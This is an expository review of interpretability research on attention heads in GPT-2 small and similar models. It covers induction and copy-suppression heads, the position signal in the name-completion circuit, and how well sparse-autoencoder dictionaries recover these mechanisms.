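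The inserted output comes from a position before the "w", so a head that raises the probability of "ax" probably carries information about the whole word. To find heads that copy single tokens, the researchers used random tokens instead of a word and measured the effect on the next token. The top-scoring heads on the two tests were mostly different. Token-copying heads tended to attend to the next token, while word-copying heads tended to attend to the last token of the next word.

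Ablation supported the division. Removing word-copying heads from Llama-2 7B made it worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy text exactly. Removing token-copying heads left it unable to copy nonsense but still able to translate. With 32 of these heads removed, it paraphrased a sentence that it should have repeated word for word. The separation was less clear in Pythia 6.9B, and some heads in Llama-2 7B scored fairly high on both kinds of attention.

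This is good evidence that heads with related copying behaviour can have different roles, and it includes the ablations that are missing for heads 5.1 and 5.5. But it doesn't support a division by prefix length, because Feucht and colleagues never varied the length of the match. Their repeated strings always gave the heads several matching tokens. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 both attend to the next token when the match is long enough, so both would probably count as token-copying heads. The long-prefix head more closely resembles the "n-gram head", which Feucht and colleagues credit to Akyürek and colleagues and describe as a generalisation of induction to sequences of several tokens.

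Some heads seem to copy a rule instead of a token or a word. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) uses path patching on prompts with worked sums whose answers are all off by one. It identifies six heads in layers 29 to 31 of Llama-2 7B that carry this change over to a new sum. They are separate from the "function vector" heads in layers 9 to 16, which also help a model follow a task shown in examples. The division is again by what the heads transfer, not by match length.

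*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) ranks heads by how well they match prefixes, once for speech and once for text. It takes the top 50 heads from each ranking and groups those that appear in only one list by input type. Some heads near the cut-off would appear in only one list by chance, so these groups alone don't establish that any head is specific to speech or text.

### Whether different roles explain the number of heads

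*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models of 1.7 billion parameters with an added component dedicated to copying. At a sequence length of 128 tokens, these models had 4 induction heads with scores above 0.3, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and they were better at repeating random sequences. This suggests that many induction heads in an ordinary model share work that a single component could do, rather than each having its own role. But we can't tell from random sequences which heads disappeared, so the remaining four could still differ in the length of match they need.

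Heads also seem able to compensate for each other during training. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* reports that in Pythia 160M, which is similar in size to GPT-2 small, some heads' induction scores rose when others' fell sharply. In the much smaller Pythia 14M, the scores mostly moved in the same direction. Heads that can compensate for each other must overlap in what they do, but not necessarily completely. For example, head 5.5 could respond to many of the same long matches as head 5.1, but head 5.1 would be a poor substitute for head 5.5 where only one token matches.

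## What induction heads report about a repeated name

Wang and colleagues traced a "position signal" to the induction and duplicate-token heads of the name-completion circuit but did not work out what it consists of. Kissane and colleagues used sparse features to propose that the signal indicates whether the repeated name first appeared before or after the word "and".

### Several explanations for one signal

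Wang and colleagues measured the signal further along the circuit, by replacing the output of the S-inhibition heads with their output on altered sentences. To invert the position signal, they swapped the first two names, so that "When Mary and John went" became "When John and Mary went", and left the second "John" in place. Other alterations changed which name recurred. The results roughly fit a sum of two effects:

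logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one. T is 1 if the output identifies the original repeated name, 0 if it identifies an unrelated name, and −1 if it identifies the other name in the sentence. With both signals intact, the logit difference was 3.55. Inverting only the token signal reduced it to 1.77, and inverting only the position signal reduced it to −0.99, so the wrong name had the higher logit.

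The position signal therefore matters more, but swapping two names changes several things at once. The first "John" moves by two tokens, which changes its absolute position and its distance from the second "John". It also becomes the first name in the sentence instead of the second, and comes before "and" instead of after it. Later heads could be using any of these differences.

Wang and colleagues favoured distance as the explanation, although Variengien, a co-author, told a reader online that they had little evidence for it. Their evidence was a test with longer sentence openings, which moved all the names by the same amount and changed the logit difference only from 3.56 to 3.57. This makes absolute position an unlikely explanation, but the test can't separate distance from the order of the names or their relation to "and", because all three stayed the same.

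The role of "and" was especially hard to notice because all 15 sentence patterns use it to join the two names. The comparison sentences with three unrelated names follow the same patterns, so they also contain "and".

### The features that matter

Kissane and colleagues ablated the features of attention layer 5 one at a time at the second occurrence of the repeated name. Hundreds of features were active there on at least one prompt, but only three of the ablations lowered the logit difference by more than 0.2 on average. Removing the error term had little effect, and the dictionaries for layers 5 and 6 reconstruct the outputs well enough for this task. The dictionary therefore probably does not miss most of the signal.

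The same three features stood out when the researchers used path patching to remove features only from the values of the S-inhibition heads. This matches the route that Wang and colleagues traced. Later heads use the features in their queries, which affects how much they attend to the name after "and".

Which feature matters depends on the order of the names:

| Feature | Prompts where it matters most | Proposed reading |
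|---|---|---|
| L5.F7515 | BABA ("When John and Mary went …") | Repeated token that came before "and" |
| L5.F27535 | BABA | Repeated token that came before "and" |
| L5.F44256 | ABBA ("When Mary and John went …") | Repeated token that came after "and" |

These readings came from a brief look at the texts where each feature is active, so they were still hypotheses. The same ablations in two other layers gave similar results, although the researchers weren't looking for features related to "and". In layer 6, which contains head 6.9, they found L6.F17410, for approximate repeats of a token that came before "and", and L6.F13836, for repeats of a name that came before "and".

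Layer 3, which contains the duplicate-token head 3.0, also has a feature, L3.F7803, labeled as active on a repeated token that "and" or "or" previously followed. In the strongest examples, "and" or "or" came before the token instead. In one of them, the feature is active on "Flores", and the earlier passage it draws on reads "and Flores drove to". The label probably reverses the order by mistake, and the feature seems to match the ABBA feature in layer 5. Such mistakes are easy to make when someone reads examples and sums them up in a short phrase.

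### How an induction head could carry this information

Head attribution assigns all three layer 5 features mainly to head 5.5. In both kinds of prompt, this head does what its label predicts and attends to the token after the first "John". That token is different in the two cases:

| Prompt | Token after the first "John" |
|---|---|
| When John and Mary went to the store, John … | and |
| When Mary and John went to the store, John … | went |

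Ordinary induction is enough to explain the signal in the BABA prompt. The head attends to "and" and copies it, as it would copy "board" after a repeated "chalk". A feature for predicting "and" by induction would be active on exactly those repeated tokens that "and" followed earlier, so L5.F7515 and L5.F27535 may simply be induction features for "and".

The ABBA prompt needs a further step, because the token after the first mention of the repeated name is "went" rather than "and". An induction head's OV circuit acts on the whole residual stream at the position it attends to, which contains more than the token's identity. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a text that contains "WebM" twice. At the second "Web", a feature in layer 5 promotes "M", and most of its activation comes through head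 5.1. One earlier feature for "M" supplies 35% of the activation, and the next seven contributors supply another 33%. Some of these indicate "M" itself, while others indicate only that the token is a single capital letter. The head therefore copies general information about the token as well as its identity.

If an earlier head has stored information at "went" showing that "and" appeared shortly before, head 5.5 can copy that information to the second "John" in the same way. Ge and colleagues found features that fit this explanation. They trained their own sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 small, along with transcoders, which are similar networks that predict an MLP's output from its input. They then held the attention weights fixed, which let them trace the prediction of "Mary" back through earlier features.

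In the BABA example, a feature at the second "John" carries information from the earlier "and" and raises the logit of "and", although "and" is not the right next word. In the ABBA example, a feature at an earlier position collects information from several preceding tokens, mainly "and", and indicates that a pair of the form "A and B" has just occurred. An induction feature then brings this information to the second "John". The heads involved were 5.5 and 6.9, as in the circuit of Wang and colleagues.

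This supports Kissane and colleagues' reading, because Ge and colleagues used different dictionaries and searched them differently. Kissane and colleagues also credit Keith Wynroe with making related observations independently. The "and" features are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one dictionary. But Ge and colleagues worked through only two prompts in detail, both of which join the names with "and". They describe their interpretation as non-rigorous and warn that their analysis may not carry over to other inputs.

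### Tests that don't use the dictionary

Kissane and colleagues tested their hypothesis by patching the model's own activations, without using sparse features. They ran the model on an altered sentence, saved the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second occurrence of the repeated name, and inserted them at the same position in a run on the original sentence. The rest of the input to that run was unchanged, so any change in later heads could only come from the patched outputs.

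One version changed three properties at once: the names, their absolute positions, and the distance between the two occurrences of the repeated name. It kept that name on the same side of "and". The other version changed only the word "and". The prompts below are made up to illustrate the changes:

| Version | Example | Effect kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | 100% |
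| New names, positions and distance | It was a nice day. When Paul and Lisa went to the store after a long lunch, Paul gave a drink to | 93% |
| Only "and" changed | When John alongside Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | 43.6% |

The percentages measure the logit difference relative to zero ablation of the same two outputs:

effect kept = (D with patched outputs − D with zeros) / (original D − D with zeros)

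where D is the average logit difference. Suppose that D is normally 3.5 and that zero ablation lowers it to 1.5. Keeping 93% of the effect would then give a logit difference of 3.36, and keeping 43.6% would give 2.37. In this example, the model would still favour the correct name with "alongside", just less strongly. The percentages describe the contribution of layers 5 and 6 at one position, not how well the model does the task overall.

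The 93% result is strong evidence that the signal does not mainly encode distance. In the example, the first "Paul" is 12 tokens before the second, while the first "John" is only eight tokens before the second. If the patched output pointed to a token 12 places back, that position would fall before the start of the original sentence. Later heads could hardly use such a pointer to choose between "John" and "Mary", yet nearly all of the effect remained.

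This result alone would also fit a signal about the order of the names, since "John" and "Paul" are each the first of two. Kissane and colleagues checked this with the "alongside" test. In that test, "John" is still the first name, at the same position and the same distance from its repeat, but more than half of the effect disappears, which would not happen if the signal depended only on order.

The patches replaced the output of all 24 heads in layers 5 and 6, so they don't show by themselves that the induction heads carry the signal. That claim depends on the attribution of the layer 5 features to head 5.5 and on the earlier path patching by Wang and colleagues. The patches left the duplicate-token heads in layers 0 and 3 untouched, so they test only the part of the position signal that passes through layers 5 and 6.

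### What remains when "and" is replaced

Kissane and colleagues concluded that the relation to "and" alone determines the position signal. This is too strong, because a substantial part of the effect survived when they replaced "and". They repeated the test with five other replacements:

| Replacement for "and" | Effect kept |
|---|---|
| plus | 67.8% |
| with | 46.9% |
| alongside | 43.6% |
| a comma | 34.5% |
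| besides | 33.2% |
| including | 28.9% |

The average is about 42%, so "alongside" is a typical case, not one chosen for its large drop. All six replacements weakened the effect, so a peculiarity of one word is unlikely to explain the result. But the amount of the effect that remained varied by a factor of more than two.

One possible reason is that the features respond partly to words with a similar meaning. If so, the signal would represent words that join two items, with "and" as the strongest example. "Plus" is probably the closest substitute for "and" in the list, and it kept the most. Kissane and colleagues don't report how active the three layer 5 features are after each replacement, which would test this directly.

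Some of the remaining effect may have nothing to do with position. The outputs of layers 5 and 6 could also indicate that "John" is a repeat, regardless of where the name first appeared. Zero ablation removes that information but replacing "and" does not, so it would count towards the remaining effect even if all the information about position were lost.

The replacements also make some sentences awkward. "When John including Mary went to the store" is barely grammatical, and the model may process it differently for reasons unrelated to the position signal. "Including" kept the least, and the comma and "besides", which also produce awkward sentences, kept little more. Grammar could therefore explain the ranking about as well as similarity to "and" could.

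A cleaner test would change the relation to "and" without changing the order of the names or producing a strange sentence. John is the second of three names in both "Lisa, John and Mary went to the store" and "Lisa and John met Mary at the store", but comes before "and" in the first sentence and after it in the second. If the relation to "and" determines most of the signal, outputs from these two sentences should have clearly different effects when patched into the same prompt.

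### "And" outside the name-completion task

The dictionaries learned their features from general web text, where sentences like those in the name-completion task are rare, so the "and" features must also be active in other contexts. The strongest examples for L3.F7803 include "tablets" after an earlier "or tablet", "rat" after "and rats", and a repeat of "Mandarin" after "and Mandarin". Another example has an ampersand in the earlier passage. For this feature at least, the repeated word needn't be a name, the repetition needn't be exact, and the joining word needn't be "and". The patching tests did not include "or" or an ampersand, so they can't show whether the signal in layers 5 and 6 is equally broad.

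The BABA features may usually perform ordinary induction. If a text has mentioned "salt and pepper" and then mentions "salt" again, predicting "and" is useful. In the name-completion task, the same output happens to distinguish the two names, because only one of them came before "and". Later heads could have learned to use it to tell the names apart, but nobody has traced this through training.

The explanation covers only names joined by a conjunction. "John met Mary at the store. John gave a drink to" has no conjunction, so the three layer 5 features should be inactive at the second "John" if their labels are right. GPT-2 small would then need other information to tell the names apart. Head 5.5 should still attend to "met", the token after the first "John", and it could copy information about the verb or about John's role as its subject. Neither Kissane and colleagues nor Ge and colleagues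 tested sentences like this.

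## Whether the dictionary recovers copy suppression

The layer-10 dictionary contains features that lower the logit of a word from earlier in the text, and they belong mainly to head 10.7. This agrees with the circuit account. But on the name-completion task, the dictionaries for the last layers reconstruct the model's activations poorly, possibly because they lack the features that heads 10.7 and 11.10 use to suppress names.

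### A feature that suppresses "paper"

The example that Kissane and colleagues give is L10.F1610, which suppresses "paper". A feature's direct effect on the logit of a token t is

effect on t = fᵢ · (u(t) · W_O dᵢ)

where fᵢ is the feature's activation, dᵢ its direction, W_O the layer's output matrix and u(t) the unembedding vector of t. Activations are never negative, so the sign depends on the part in brackets. For "paper", this part is strongly negative. DFA traces the feature's activation to earlier occurrences of "paper", and head 10.7 has the highest weight-based score of the 12 heads in the layer.

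The researchers already knew about copy suppression, so this match was not blind. Someone who had never heard of suppression might have dismissed L10.F1610, because it mainly makes certain tokens less probable, and the tokens it promotes may form no pattern.

Expectations can't have influenced the link to head 10.7, though, because it comes from the lengths of the slices in the dictionary. A link based on one feature is still only modest evidence, since an unrelated feature would have its largest slice in head 10.7 about one time in 12. Kissane and colleagues mention suppression features in the plural but give only this one as an example.

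The researchers found the new feature families in GPT-2 small quickly, while reading random features. This suggests that suppression features are not extremely rare. If only one in a thousand of the active features in layer 10 were a suppression feature, a random sample of 30 would have about a 3% chance of including one.

The automatic test for induction features starts from the token a feature promotes most, so it can't detect suppression. A version for head 10.7 would start from the token a feature lowers most and check whether the feature is active only after that token has appeared. Kissane and colleagues report no such test, so the share of head 10.7's features that suppress copies is unknown.

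### What the feature leaves out

McDougall and colleagues describe copy suppression in three steps, and L10.F1610 provides evidence for two of them:

| Step | Evidence from the feature |
|---|---|
| Earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared | None |
| The head attends to the earlier occurrence | DFA traces the activation to that occurrence |
| The head lowers the token's logit | The feature has a strongly negative effect on that logit |

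The dictionary takes in the head's output after the attention weights have been computed. A high activation therefore indicates that the head attended to "paper", but not why it did so. The feature would look much the same if head 10.7 attended to earlier words regardless of what the model was about to predict.

In the made-up text "The paper covered the fire. Readers wrote to the", the model might well predict "paper" at the final "the", but it should predict a verb at "Readers". If the copy-suppression label is right, the feature should be active at the final "the" but not at "Readers". If the head lowers the probability of any word that has already appeared, the feature should be active at both. Examples of strong activations can't distinguish these cases, because they show the text but not what the model predicted before layer 10.

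Researchers could get the missing information by applying the logit lens to the input of layer 10 at every position that follows a "paper" and comparing the rank of "paper" among the predictions with the feature's activation. They would also need to read cases where the model predicts a repeat of "paper" and the feature is inactive. Kissane and colleagues ran comparable tests of rival labels for the "board" feature but report none for "paper". Their evidence supports suppression of earlier tokens, which is a broader label than copy suppression.

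### The missing entries for heads 10.7 and 11.10

The published table of notable heads in GPT-2 small lists six heads from layer 10 (10.1, 10.4, 10.5, 10.6, 10.10 and 10.11) and one from layer 11 (11.3). It omits heads 10.7 and 11.10. Its summary of layer 10 includes groups such as assertions about physical properties, counterfactual statements and the completion of capital letters, but doesn't mention suppression. However, the same paper attributes suppression features to head 10.7, and Krzyzanowski included this head in his list of matches with earlier labels.

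This omission is weak evidence against the dictionary, because the table was not meant to be complete. Krzyzanowski recorded his groupings for all 144 heads in a public spreadsheet. The table also leaves out head 9.1, which the paper identifies as the main source of its succession features, and head 9.6, which it identifies as a main source of features that predict names.

The researchers don't say which heads in the name-completion circuit lacked features for their role there. They suggest that completing names may not be these heads' main task, but this explanation would not work well for head 10.7. McDougall and colleagues attribute most of that head's direct effect on web text to copy suppression (76.9% by their main measure), so suppression features should be prominent among its top ten features.

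The dictionary evidence is weaker for head 11.10. The example of suppression comes from layer 10, and the one notable head in layer 11 is 11.3, which Kissane and colleagues describe as tracking long-range context, "possibly for output confidence calibration". This description is a guess from reading features, whereas McDougall and colleagues measured the effect of head 10.7 on the model's confidence.

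### Replacing late layers with their reconstructions

A stronger challenge comes from a test of whole layers. Kissane and colleagues kept the error term in their work on the position signal, so an incomplete dictionary did not impair the model, but they left it out of this test. They ran GPT-2 small on IOI prompts with one layer's attention output replaced by the dictionary's reconstruction. They measured the average logit difference and the KL divergence from the original predictions, and compared both with the results of mean-ablating the same layer.

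| Layer replaced | Average logit difference |
|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Roughly unchanged |
| 0, 7 and 8 | Notably lower |
| 9 to 11 | Higher than in the original model |

With the late-layer dictionaries, the model preferred the correct name more strongly, but the KL divergence was also relatively high, so the reconstructions had changed the predictions considerably. The researchers concluded that these dictionaries were probably distorting the computation. They suspected that features for the negative name movers were missing, but did not investigate.

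Losing suppression would produce both effects, because a reconstruction without the contributions of heads 10.7 and 11.10 leaves the logit of "Mary" too high. Suppose "Mary" has a probability of 49% and "John" 1.4%, in line with the averages Wang and colleagues found. If the reconstruction loses enough suppression to raise the logit of "Mary" by 1, the logit difference rises by 1, the probability of "Mary" rises to 72%, and the KL divergence is about 0.12.

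The logit difference can also rise because the logit of "John" falls. If the reconstruction lowers that logit by 1 and changes nothing else, the difference again rises by 1, but the KL divergence is only about 0.005 because "John" was already improbable. A high KL divergence therefore fits lost suppression better than a change confined to "John". It doesn't establish lost suppression, because a poor reconstruction may change the logits of many unrelated tokens. Reporting the two names' logits separately would show which of them changed.

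The layer 9 result also counts against the researchers' suspicion. The circuit's two negative heads are in layers 10 and 11, so a failure to rebuild their output can't explain an increase when only layer 9 is replaced. Layer 9 contains the name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and losing some of their output should weaken the prediction of the correct name. Other errors must therefore cause the increase, and they may also contribute in layers 10 and 11.

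Kissane and colleagues then replaced several layers in the same run, grouped by the heads that Wang and colleagues had found in them. They recomputed each reconstruction in turn, so earlier replacements affected later layers. The dictionaries for the previous-token heads (layers 2 and 4) and the induction heads (layers 5 and 6) again seemed good enough for feature-level analysis. The dictionaries for the S-inhibition heads (layers 7 and 8) and for the name movers and negative name movers (layers 9 to 11) did not seem good enough, so the researchers could not trace the whole name-completion circuit through features.

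The grouped test can't isolate suppression, because the name movers and the negative heads are in the same group of layers. Head 10.0, which copies the correct name, shares a layer with head 10.7. Replacing that layer's output may damage both, with opposite effects on the logit difference.

### Rare names and limited dictionaries

Kissane and colleagues offer a more general explanation for the difference between the middle and late layers. Middle-layer features may apply to any name, such as one that marks a repeated token, while late-layer features may be specific to one name, such as one that predicts "Mary". The late layers would then need many more features, and each would be active on little of the training text, so the dictionary would have few examples to learn it from.

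This explanation could account for missing suppression features. The "paper" feature is specific to one word, and suppressing "Mary" might require a separate feature. A dictionary could therefore contain suppression features for common words but lack them for many names, which would be consistent with both the "paper" feature and the poor results on IOI.

Rarity alone doesn't predict that the logit difference will rise, because it would affect both the copying and the suppression of names. If a layer-10 dictionary lost the same fraction of each, the result would depend on which contribution was larger. The logit difference would rise only if the dictionary lost more suppression than copying, or if some other error favoured the correct name.

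The size of the dictionary could matter too. McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 suppresses the attended token across most of GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. If each token needed its own feature, this behaviour alone would need more than the 24,576 features that the layer-10 dictionary has for all 12 heads. Kissane and colleagues raise the same problem for induction. In their two-layer model, features that each predict a particular token by induction made up 5% of all active features, and they warn that several such families of features might require extremely wide dictionaries.

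The comparison across layers doesn't support dictionary size as the whole explanation. The layer-7 dictionary has twice the usual number of features, but its reconstruction still notably lowers the logit difference, while the layer-6 dictionary performs well with the usual number. Accuracy on ordinary text doesn't predict the result either, since the dictionaries for layers 10 and 11 recover more of the loss on web text than the layer-6 dictionary does.

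At the end of an IOI sentence, head 10.0 copies "Mary" while head 10.7 suppresses it. If these two events often coincide in web text, the jointly trained dictionary could also merge them into one feature with large slices in both heads. The reconstruction would then include suppression, but it would be hard to recognise because the feature's total effect might be to promote "Mary". A ranking by weight-based score would probably miss this feature too.

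### Dictionaries built from known answers

To judge how well a sparse autoencoder represents the name-completion task, it would help to know what a good dictionary looks like. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built one from the known properties of each prompt. They described an IOI sentence by its indirect object (IO), its repeated name (S) and the order of the first two names, and approximated a head's activation on prompt p as

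a(p) ≈ average + v(IO) + v(S) + v(order)

The vector for "Mary" as the indirect object is the average activation over prompts where "Mary" has that role, minus the average over all prompts. The vectors for the other properties are computed the same way. This method doesn't need a sparse autoencoder, but someone has to know which properties matter.

They then trained autoencoders on individual heads of GPT-2 small, using either IOI prompts or OpenWebText, and compared all the dictionaries using two tests. In the sufficiency test, they replaced the activations of a group of heads with reconstructions and divided the resulting logit difference by the original one. In the necessity test, they removed the reconstruction and kept only the average activation and the error term. If a dictionary has captured everything needed for the task, this should harm performance as much as mean ablation does.

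Standard autoencoders trained on IOI prompts did well on both tests, while those trained on OpenWebText did not. Makelov and colleagues think the training data explain the difference. This supports the idea that web-trained dictionaries fail on names because the relevant cases are too rare. IOI prompts are also much easier to represent than web text, because they differ little except in the names and their order.

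The result also suggests that adding features is not enough. Each web-trained dictionary had 8,192 features for one head's activations, compared with an average of 2,048 per head in Kissane and colleagues' layer-10 dictionary. But 20% to 90% of the features were dead, depending on the dictionary, and the researchers didn't tune the training exhaustively. Better-trained dictionaries of the same size might have done well.

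Another test was whether a dictionary allows precise edits. With the supervised dictionary, replacing one vector changes the indirect object from "John" to "Mary". Web-trained autoencoders required many more feature changes for a noticeable effect, and sometimes even 32 changes failed. Newer kinds of autoencoder trained on IOI prompts came close to the supervised dictionary with two changes, so the poor results are not inherent in sparse features.

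A dictionary doesn't always have a separate feature for each name. In a dictionary for the name mover 9.9, Makelov and colleagues found one feature for "Ashley" alone and another for a group of 23 names that included "Elijah", "Andrew" and "Emma". They suggest that their autoencoders mostly represent names through small, overlapping groups. If the layer-10 dictionary does the same, it could represent the suppression of "Mary" through several features that each cover other names too. The lack of a "Mary" feature therefore wouldn't show that the dictionary fails to capture this suppression.

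A dictionary can also miss information because the same activation contains a stronger signal. The queries of head 10.0 contain both the correct name and the repeated one, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. With suitable settings, autoencoders learned a feature for most of the 216 names as the correct name, but no autoencoder learned one for more than 22 of them as the repeated name. Larger dictionaries, with up to 8,192 features, didn't fix this.

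The supervised vectors for correct names were somewhat longer, and when the researchers shrank them, the autoencoders learned more features for repeated names. They call this effect occlusion. Occlusion could hide head 10.7's suppression in the joined output of layer 10 if other heads write more strongly about the same names, but the experiment on head 10.0 doesn't show whether they do.

These results bear on copy suppression only indirectly. Makelov and colleagues computed supervised dictionaries for all 26 heads of the circuit, including the two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10. Their reported autoencoder results cover the name movers, the backup name movers and heads earlier in the circuit, but not the negative heads.

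Their analysis of head 10.0 suggests how to test for the step the "paper" feature leaves out. They split the head's attention scores into interactions between supervised vectors in the query and key. The vector for the correct name in the query came largely from the outputs of heads 9.6 and 9.9, so it reflected a prediction the model had already begun to make. This vector lowered the head's attention to that name. Copy suppression in head 10.7 requires the opposite sign, because a prediction of "Mary" should increase the head's attention to "Mary".

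### An experiment that would decide

The error term offers a direct way to find out whether the layer-10 dictionary has lost head 10.7's suppression. Like the features, the constant and the error each have a slice for head 10.7. With d(i, 7), b(7) and ε(7) for those slices, W for the head's own output matrix and u for the unembedding vector of "Mary", the head's direct contribution to the logit of "Mary" is

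u · W z(7) = Σᵢ fᵢ [u · W d(i, 7)] + u · W b(7) + u · W ε(7)

apart from the effect of layer normalisation. Suppose that the contribution is −2.0 on average, with −0.4 from the features, −0.1 from the constant and −1.5 from the error. The dictionary would then have missed three-quarters of the suppression. If the features supplied −1.8 instead, missing suppression could hardly explain the change in the logit difference.

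Two replacements would test whether the missing part causes the increase. The first would replace the whole of layer 10 with its reconstruction except for head 10.7's slice, which would keep its original value. The other would replace only that slice. In both runs, the researchers should hold layer 11 fixed, because head 11.10 suppresses a name more when head 10.7 suppresses it less. They should also record the logits of both names:

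| Replacement | If lost suppression causes the increase | If other errors cause it |
|---|---|---|
| All of layer 10 except head 10.7 | The increase disappears | The increase remains |
| Only head 10.7 | The logit of "Mary" rises and accounts for most of the increase | The logit of "Mary" changes little |

The same procedure would work for head 11.10 in layer 11, where no later attention layer can compensate.

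If the dictionary does turn out to miss suppression, researchers could test three possible reasons. To test rarity, they could collect cases from OpenWebText that meet the three conditions of McDougall and colleagues, and measure how much of the suppression is left in the dictionary's error for tokens of different frequencies. A small share for "paper" and a large share for uncommon names would support this explanation. A wider dictionary trained on the same text would test whether size is the limit. A dictionary trained on head 10.7 alone, like those of Friedman and colleagues, would show whether joint training had hidden the features.

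## Whether a head has one job or several

McDougall and colleagues conclude that head 10.7 has one main job, copy suppression. Kissane and colleagues estimate from their census that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small are polysemantic, meaning they have several unrelated jobs. Both claims can be true, because head 10.7 could be among the rest, but the published counts don't show how the census classed it.

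The claims would be compatible even if the census had classed head 10.7 as polysemantic, because McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the head's effect comes from one behaviour, while the census only counted kinds of behaviour.

### The counts behind the 90%

Krzyzanowski sorted the 144 heads by whether each head's top ten features seemed to belong together:

| Class | Top ten features | Heads | Share |
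|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibly monosemantic | All related | 14 | 9.7% |
| Plausibly monosemantic, minor exceptions | All related except one or two | 8 | 5.6% |
| Plausibly bisemantic | Two clear groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| Polysemantic | Anything else | 118 | 81.9% |

The headline figure of 90% includes every head outside the table's first row (130 of 144). Counting the eight heads with minor exceptions as having one job lowers the figure to 85%, and including only the heads labeled polysemantic in the table lowers it to 82%.

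The exceptions could easily come from the dictionary. In the separate check of feature quality, the raters could interpret only about 80% of features. Suppose a head has one job and each of its top ten features has an independent 80% chance of showing it clearly. All ten would show it only 11% of the time, and one or two would fail to 57% of the time. A rule that requires all ten to match would misclassify most such heads.

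But noise of this size can't explain the whole result. If every head had one job, about 98 of the 144 would have at most two exceptions, but the census found 22. So the conclusion that most heads write several kinds of feature is much better supported than the exact figure of 90%.

Kissane and colleagues call their figures for polysemantic heads a lower bound, because one unrelated feature is enough to show that a head has more than one job. This reasoning holds only if the feature reflects a real second job. They also acknowledge that the annotator may have missed abstract patterns that connect the features, and that the dictionary may have learned misleading features. Either error would make the figures too high.

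The census's main finding has also been described differently in later work. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites the census as reporting failed attempts to interpret more than 90% of GPT-2's heads, but the census reported finding several jobs in a head, not failing to find any.

### A head that matters for two tasks

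The top features of head 10.2 suggested two unrelated jobs. Some copy a digit from earlier in the text, such as the 8 in "Image 2/8" when a later caption begins "Image 5/". Others predict the characters at the end of a web link, such as those that follow "pic.twitter.com/".

Kissane and colleagues tested this without the dictionary. They wrote artificial prompts for each task, zero-ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time, and measured the change in loss. On both tasks, ablating head 10.2 raised the loss more than ablating any other head in the layer.

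This is good evidence that the head contributes to both tasks. A single copying rule can't easily explain the result, because the link prompts ended in random characters that the model couldn't have copied from earlier text. But if later layers rely on a head for a constant output, replacing that output with zeros could make the head rank first on almost any task. A third task, unrelated to digits or links, would have tested this, but they report only two.

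The experiment also covers one head out of 130, chosen because its features looked unrelated. It shows that reading features can reveal a polysemantic head, and Luger and colleagues describe another in *HeadVis*. But we can't estimate from one success how often the other classifications are right.

### From unrelated features to separate jobs

The census supports a claim about how many jobs a head has only if the head's top ten features represent what it does, a reader can tell whether those features are related, and unrelated features mean separate jobs. Head 6.9 is useful for testing all three premises because circuit analysis had already identified it as an induction head. Most of the features that belong mainly to this head are induction features, each for a different token.

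A dictionary may represent a head with one job using many features that look unrelated. For example, a feature that predicts "F" and one that predicts "M" are active on different texts and promote different tokens, but an OV circuit that copies whatever the head attends to produces both. The dictionary needs many features to represent this circuit because each feature can only add a fixed direction, and "F" and "M" require different directions. The number of features therefore reflects the variety of what the head writes.

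Counting features can also underestimate how many jobs a head has. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found a head that repeats names both by induction and by "parroting", which doesn't require a matching passage. If a dictionary represented both behaviours with one feature for each name, the head would appear to have a single job.

Head 6.9's top ten features may not represent the whole head. All ten were induction features, but 41 of the 158 features attributed mainly to the head failed the automatic test for induction. If ten features were drawn at random from the 158, all ten would pass only about 4% of the time. Either the ranking favours an unusually uniform group, or many of the 41 perform a kind of induction that the test misses.

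Even a random sample of ten features would often miss a head's minor job. If a second job accounts for 10% of the head's features, the sample will include none of those features 35% of the time.

A reader can judge whether a head's features are related, but head 5.10 is a borderline case. Its top ten features all respond to the context of a passage and promote words that suit it. Krzyzanowski classed the head as polysemantic because some of the contexts were unrelated, but Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that one could call it a monosemantic "context" head.

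The census seems to treat similar cases differently. It marks head 9.0 as plausibly monosemantic, although the head's features cover what is happening to time, where focus should be and actions done to eyes. Head 9.9 has the same mark, although its description combines copying with "some induction".

The disagreement is partly about whether to count a head's jobs by rule or by subject. Head 6.9 has one job if we count by rule and more than a hundred if we count by subject. Head 5.10 may also have one job by rule. The census counted head 6.9 by rule and head 5.10 by subject, so the two classifications don't measure the same thing.

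There is independent evidence that induction is better described as a single rule. Head 6.9 attends to the expected token even on random sequences, where it can't rely on familiar pairs. A similar test for head 5.10 would take topics absent from its top features and check whether attending to a word from each topic makes related words more probable. "Context" would describe a general rule if this worked for almost any topic, but if it worked for only a few, the head would more plausibly have several separate associations.

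### Share of effect and number of jobs

A head can have one dominant job and many minor ones. The following made-up head has ten features, and its effect is the average change in the prediction when a feature is active, multiplied by the number of tokens where that happens:

| Job | Features | Active tokens per feature, out of 10,000 | Average change when active | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
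| Suppress copied words | 2 | 400 | 0.1 | 80 |
| Eight unrelated jobs | 8 | 25 each | 0.1 | 20 |

If the effects simply add up, copy suppression explains 80% of what this head does, even though eight of its ten features do something else. It would then be correct both to say, with McDougall and colleagues, that the head has one main role and to call it polysemantic, as an annotator who read its ten features might.

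The preserving ablation left 23.1% of head 10.7's effect unexplained, but that figure doesn't show how many other jobs the head has. The remainder could come from dozens of small jobs, or mostly from suppressing related word forms. The census count has the opposite limitation, because it gives a feature active on one token in a million the same weight as one active every few sentences.

The share of effect is the more useful measure for predicting what a head does on typical web text, but it can be misleading on unusual text. Predicting the ends of links might account for very little of head 10.2's average effect, since few tokens in ordinary text belong to links, but it could still be the head's main contribution in a post that contains a link.

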